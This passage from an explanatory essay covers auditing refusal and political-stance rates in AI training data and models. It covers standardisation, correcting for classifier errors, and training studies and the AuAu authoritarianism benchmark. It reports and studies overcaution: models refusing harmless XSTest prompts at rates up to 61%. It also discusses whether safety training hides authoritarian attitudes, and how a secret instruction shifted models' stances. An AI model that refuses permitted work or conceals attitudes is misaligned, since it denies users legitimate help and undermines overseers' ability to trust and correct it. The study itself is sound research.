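Two Llama 2 models from 2023 account for most of the offensiveness figure. The other 14 models average about 5%, and one of them never refused. Adding an identity also affected refusal rates. Qwen1.5-32B, for example, refused 17% of the offensiveness requests with an identity and none without one. An auditor comparing datasets should therefore check whether their standing instructions differ.

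### Standardising to a common mix

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates between a young population and an old one. They calculate the rate in each age group, then ask what the total would be if both populations had the same ages. For refusals, the calculation is

standardised rate = sum over request types of (share in the common mix × refusal rate for that type)

With a common mix of 20% harmful requests, both datasets have a standardised rate of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 2% = 17.6%.

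The auditor has to choose the common mix of harmful and harmless requests, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 70% and 5%. Model A is better on both counts, but its standardised rate is lower than model B's if 10% of requests are harmful (9.9% against 11.5%) and higher if 30% are (27.7% against 24.5%). The separate rates for harmful and harmless requests are therefore more informative than any single total.

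Estimating a separate rate for each type of request requires enough labels of each type. A random sample of 200 responses from the 10% dataset would include only about 20 responses to harmful requests, which gives a margin of about ±18 points for the 80% rate. The auditor can reduce this margin by sampling responses to harmful requests more heavily.

Detector errors also affect the rates for harmful and harmless requests differently. With the error rates that Quan and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, the flagged share would be 72% for harmful requests, where the true rate is 80%. For harmless requests it would be 3.6%, almost double the true rate of 2%. The auditor therefore needs to correct each rate separately before combining them.

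### When the harm labels are wrong

Standardising also requires knowing which requests are harmful, and those labels usually come from a classifier. The classifier might, for example, correctly label 90% of harmful requests but also label 10% of harmless ones as harmful.

| | 10% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for requests labelled harmful | 41% | 64% |
| Refusal rate for requests labelled harmless | 3.0% | 5.5% |
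| Standardised to 20% labelled harmful | 10.6% | 17.2% |

The model still behaves identically in both datasets, but now it seems more cautious in the 30% dataset on both kinds of request. In the 10% dataset, half of the requests labelled harmful are harmless, which lowers the measured refusal rate for that label. Standardising only shrinks the false difference from 15.6 points to 6.7.

If the auditor knows the classifier's error rates, the adjusted count can correct this. In the 10% dataset, the classifier labels 18% of all requests harmful, which corrects to (18% − 10%)/0.8 = 10%. It labels 75.3% of the refused requests harmful, which corrects to 81.6%. Refused requests make up 9.8% of the dataset, so refused harmful requests make up 81.6% of that, or 8% of the dataset. Dividing this 8% by the 10% of requests that are harmful gives the true refusal rate for harmful requests, 80%.

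This correction assumes that the classifier errs equally often on refused and answered requests. That may be false, because harmful requests that the model answered are probably less blatant than those it refused. If the classifier recognised 95% of the refused harmful requests but only 70% of the answered ones, the corrected rate would be 85%. A judge that sees the response may also be more likely to label a request harmful because it was refused, so the judge should see only the request.

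### Overcaution, appropriate refusal and inability

A total refusal rate combines three things that an auditor would usually judge differently. Each has its own denominator.

| Question | Rate that answers it |
|---|---|
| Is the model overcautious? | Refusals among harmless requests that it could fulfil |
| Does it refuse what it should? | Refusals among requests that it should refuse |
| Does it admit what it cannot do? | Refusals among requests that it cannot fulfil |

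A high rate is bad in the first row and good in the other two. The last row matters because some refusals come from missing information or skills, as in the scheme by von Recum and colleagues. When a passage lacks the answer, a reply that points this out is good behaviour, and counting it as overcaution would penalise honesty. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list inability and missing context among the reasons for refusing, but their phrase matching counts refusals of every kind in one "false refusal" rate.

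The share of refusals that were unnecessary depends on the mix of requests as well as on overcaution, so it is not a reliable measure of overcaution by itself. In the example, harmless requests make up 18% of the refusals in the 10% dataset and 6% in the 30% dataset.

Tests such as XSTest correctly measure overcaution as a share of harmless requests, but their harmless requests are unusual because all of them look dangerous. If 1% of ordinary harmless requests looked dangerous, and a model refused 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it would refuse about 0.5% of harmless requests in ordinary use, compared with 40% on the test. The test is useful for comparing models, but its refusal rate doesn't measure how often users get unnecessary refusals.

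### How refusals in training data change a model

An auditor of training data usually wants to know how the refusals will affect a model. In an early experiment, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) added 100, 200 or 500 refusals of unsafe requests to 1,000 ordinary responses. They trained four small models on each of three such collections. The table averages the twelve results.

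| Refusals added | Share of training examples | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| 100 | 9% | 78% | 15% |
| 200 | 17% | 82% | 18% |
| 500 | 33% | 85% | 19% |

The first 100 refusals had most of the effect, and the next 400 added little. The trained models learned to refuse some requests far more than others, so their refusal rates did not simply match the rate in their data. With 500 refusals added, the models also refused between 7% and 34% of the harmless prompts as a side effect, depending on the model and the ordinary responses in the mix.

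An and colleagues also trained models on the responses without the requests. In one case, adding 500 refusals raised a Llama model's refusal rate from 38% to 85% on unsafe requests and from 12% to 29% on harmless XSTest prompts. These refusals explained which safety rule applied, so the model could learn a policy from them alone.

More recent work kept the number of safety examples fixed and changed their wording. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) combined 1,024 ordinary examples with 256 responses to harmful requests. They split each safety response into a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of why the request is harmful, then trained models on different parts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, counting partial refusals of harmless prompts as refusals.

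| Safety responses contain | Harmful AdvBench requests refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and explanation | 98% | 61% |
| Statement only | 97% | 52% |
| Explanation only | 98% | 29% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 96% | 20% |

Safety responses make up 20% of the examples in every row, but the rate of unnecessary refusals ranges from 20% to 61%. A phrase list would make the comparison even more misleading, because it would find refusals in about 20% of the examples in the top two rows and hardly any in the others, although all four models refuse nearly every harmful AdvBench request. On another set of harmful requests, dropping the statement did raise the model's compliance rate slightly, from 2% to 6%.

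Kim and Kim then tested whether models link refusal statements to particular words. They chose five words, including "shoot" and "steal", and made a version of the training data for each. In each version, a refusal statement began only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing that version's word. They tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word. On average, models complied with requests containing their own target word about 11 percentage points less often than models trained on the other four versions. Each comparison is noisy, since one request changes the rate by two points, but the drop appeared for all five words.

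Refusal rates seem to depend on repeated wording as well as meaning. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 29% to 56%. Replacing similar stock refusals with 15 different ones lowered the rate from 61% to 45%.

The results above come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, trained on fewer than 2,000 examples. Kim and Kim found the same trend with other model sizes and larger safety datasets, but the effects could be weaker in a model trained on far more data. Even so, the results give an auditor good reason to record not only the number of refusals but also which requests were refused, how varied the wording is and whether the refusals include an explanation.

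### One-sided texts and bias

When reporting stance rates, an auditor should separate the share of texts that take a side from the balance between the sides. A collection of 500 essays for a policy and 500 against it consists entirely of one-sided texts but favours neither side. Another collection might have only 2% one-sided texts, all on the same side.

A dataset can appear to lean left or right because of its mix of topics. Suppose 30% of texts about the environment lean left and 10% lean right, while the figures for texts about crime are reversed. A dataset with 80% environmental texts and 20% crime texts has 26% left-leaning and 14% right-leaning texts. A dataset with 80% crime texts and 20% environmental texts has the opposite split, even though the rates within each topic are the same. Standardised to equal numbers of texts on each topic, both datasets have 20% on each side. Ceron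 and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each policy separately when they compare training documents with model opinions.

Standardising can also remove bias that the auditor cares about, because a publisher can favour one party by writing mostly about the issues on which that party is popular, even if each article is fair. The standardised balance is the right figure for judging how a dataset treats each issue, but the unstandardised balance is the right one for judging which arguments a model will read most often.

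Quoted views complicate the comparison in a similar way. The strong opinions in an archive of parliamentary speeches show little about the archivist's politics. If the archive has twice as many speeches from one party, that could reflect the archivist's choices or the number of seats each party held. Reporting the stance rate with and without quoted material shows how much the quotations affect the balance of stances.

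Calling a balance of stances biased also requires a standard for what the balance should be. If 70% of the texts that take a side support a policy, the balance differs from an equal split but matches a public in which 70% of people support the policy. On a factual question with strong evidence, an equal split would mislead readers. People who agree on the measured balance can still disagree about the standard, and labeling more texts won't resolve that.

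An auditor can test a model's even-handedness more directly by sending it matched requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. If the model writes 95% of the supporting essays but only 60% of the opposing ones, it treats the sides unequally. A dataset of its ordinary responses may not show this, because users may rarely ask for both.

### The AuAu benchmark

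The most detailed recent example of a corrected stance rate comes from *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, June 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes. It defines authoritarianism by three components: support for harming people when an authority approves, obedience to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. It tests 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States in four ways.

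- **Questionnaire with fixed options:** The model rates its agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists developed for people.
- **Questionnaire with free answers:** The model discusses the same statements in its own words. Three language-model judges read the answer, and it counts as authoritarian only if all three agree.
- **Scenarios:** The model chooses one of five responses to each of 120 situations. In one of them, a city has to decide how to punish looters after a disaster.
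- **Writing tasks:** The model answers 1,000 realistic requests for texts on political issues, none of which asks for a particular view. A fine-tuned judge checks whether the text endorses any of the three components without enough criticism.

The table gives the share of authoritarian responses for five of the models. The figures for free answers and writing tasks are adjusted counts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

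| | Fixed options | Free answers | Scenarios | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 20B | 37.7% | 79.0% (51.6–100) | 24.6% | 5.2% (2.9–9.6) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29.0% | 52.4% (34.4–100) | 29.5% | 7.7% (4.8–14.1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.1% | 31.0% (18.3–61.9) | 21.8% | 2.2% (1.0–4.8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1% | 21.4% (11.0–42.4) | 20.4% | 1.2% (0.4–2.6) |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 38.2% | 15.1% (3.9–33.6) | 26.4% | 2.1% (0.9–4.3) |
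| Choosing at random | 44.7% | – | 40.0% | – |

The intervals for free answers are wide because the three judges together have a sensitivity of only 38%. Their false positive rate is 3%, so J is 0.35 and the correction nearly triples any error in the flagged share. A corrected rate of 79% corresponds to a flagged share of about 31%. If the judges' sensitivity were 50%, the same flagged share would give a corrected rate of 59%. If it were 30%, the corrected rate would exceed 100%. The researchers measured these error rates on 200 labelled answers, half of which an earlier judge had flagged, and reweighted the answers to match the full set. Their bootstrap resamples the labelled answers, so the intervals include the uncertainty in the error rates.

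The judge for the writing tasks has a sensitivity of 58% and a false positive rate that rounds to zero. These figures come from only about 60 labelled texts, because the researchers used the rest of their 296 to train the judge. But the lowest rate in the study, 0.5% for GPT-5 Mini, implies that the judge flagged about 0.3% of that model's texts, so its false positive rate on them can't be higher than that. If the false positive rate is similar for the other models, false positives explain little of Grok's 7.7%.

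The human labels are another source of uncertainty. In a pilot, two researchers agreed poorly on which texts were authoritarian, with Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to κ) between 0.23 and 0.37. They discussed their disagreements and raised the threshold for calling a text authoritarian. A lower threshold would have given higher rates.

### Two readings of the gap

Models gave authoritarian responses to 18% to 53% of fixed-option questionnaire items, but to less than 8% of writing tasks. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that questionnaires may bring out attitudes that safety training hides in ordinary use. If so, the low rates in writing tasks are only partly reassuring, because the attitudes could resurface in situations the training didn't cover.

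In the same study, a secret instruction to promote authoritarian views made 15 of the 17 models agree more with authoritarian statements and greatly increased authoritarian content in their writing. This shows that whoever deploys a model can easily change its stance rate. These changes are weak evidence of hidden attitudes, because a model that merely follows instructions would do the same.

The other reading is that the questionnaires don't measure a stable attitude in language models. Across 14 models, scores on the fixed options had a correlation of 0.01 with rates in the writing tasks, so the questionnaires lack predictive validity. Answers to items meant to measure the same trait were often inconsistent. Some models also scored close to what random choices would give. The researchers use zero as the reference point because someone who rejects authoritarianism would score near zero,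 but by that standard a weak model that picks options almost at random would look highly authoritarian.

The second reading fits the fixed options better. Free answers are harder to interpret. Their correlation with the writing tasks was 0.65, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.91, so they may capture something real, but 14 models are too few to tell how much. The scenarios had a similar correlation, 0.56, with an interval that just includes zero.

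Part of the gap needs neither explanation, because the questionnaire and the writing tasks call for different kinds of answer. On every questionnaire item, the model has to judge an authoritarian claim or its opposite, whereas it can respond to a request to write about a country's politics with a balanced text. The researchers checked whether their writing tasks were too mild by comparing 115 that seemed likely to draw out authoritarian views with the other 885. Rates were slightly higher on the 115 for some models, including Grok and GigaChat, but there was no clear trend across models.

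The writing tasks come closest to measuring how often users will read authoritarian text. Even those rates apply only to political writing requests in single exchanges, so the share of authoritarian responses among all of a model's responses could be much lower. Testing for hidden attitudes would take a different experiment, such as checking whether questionnaire scores predict which models drift towards authoritarian views in long conversations. The benchmark includes only single-turn conversations.
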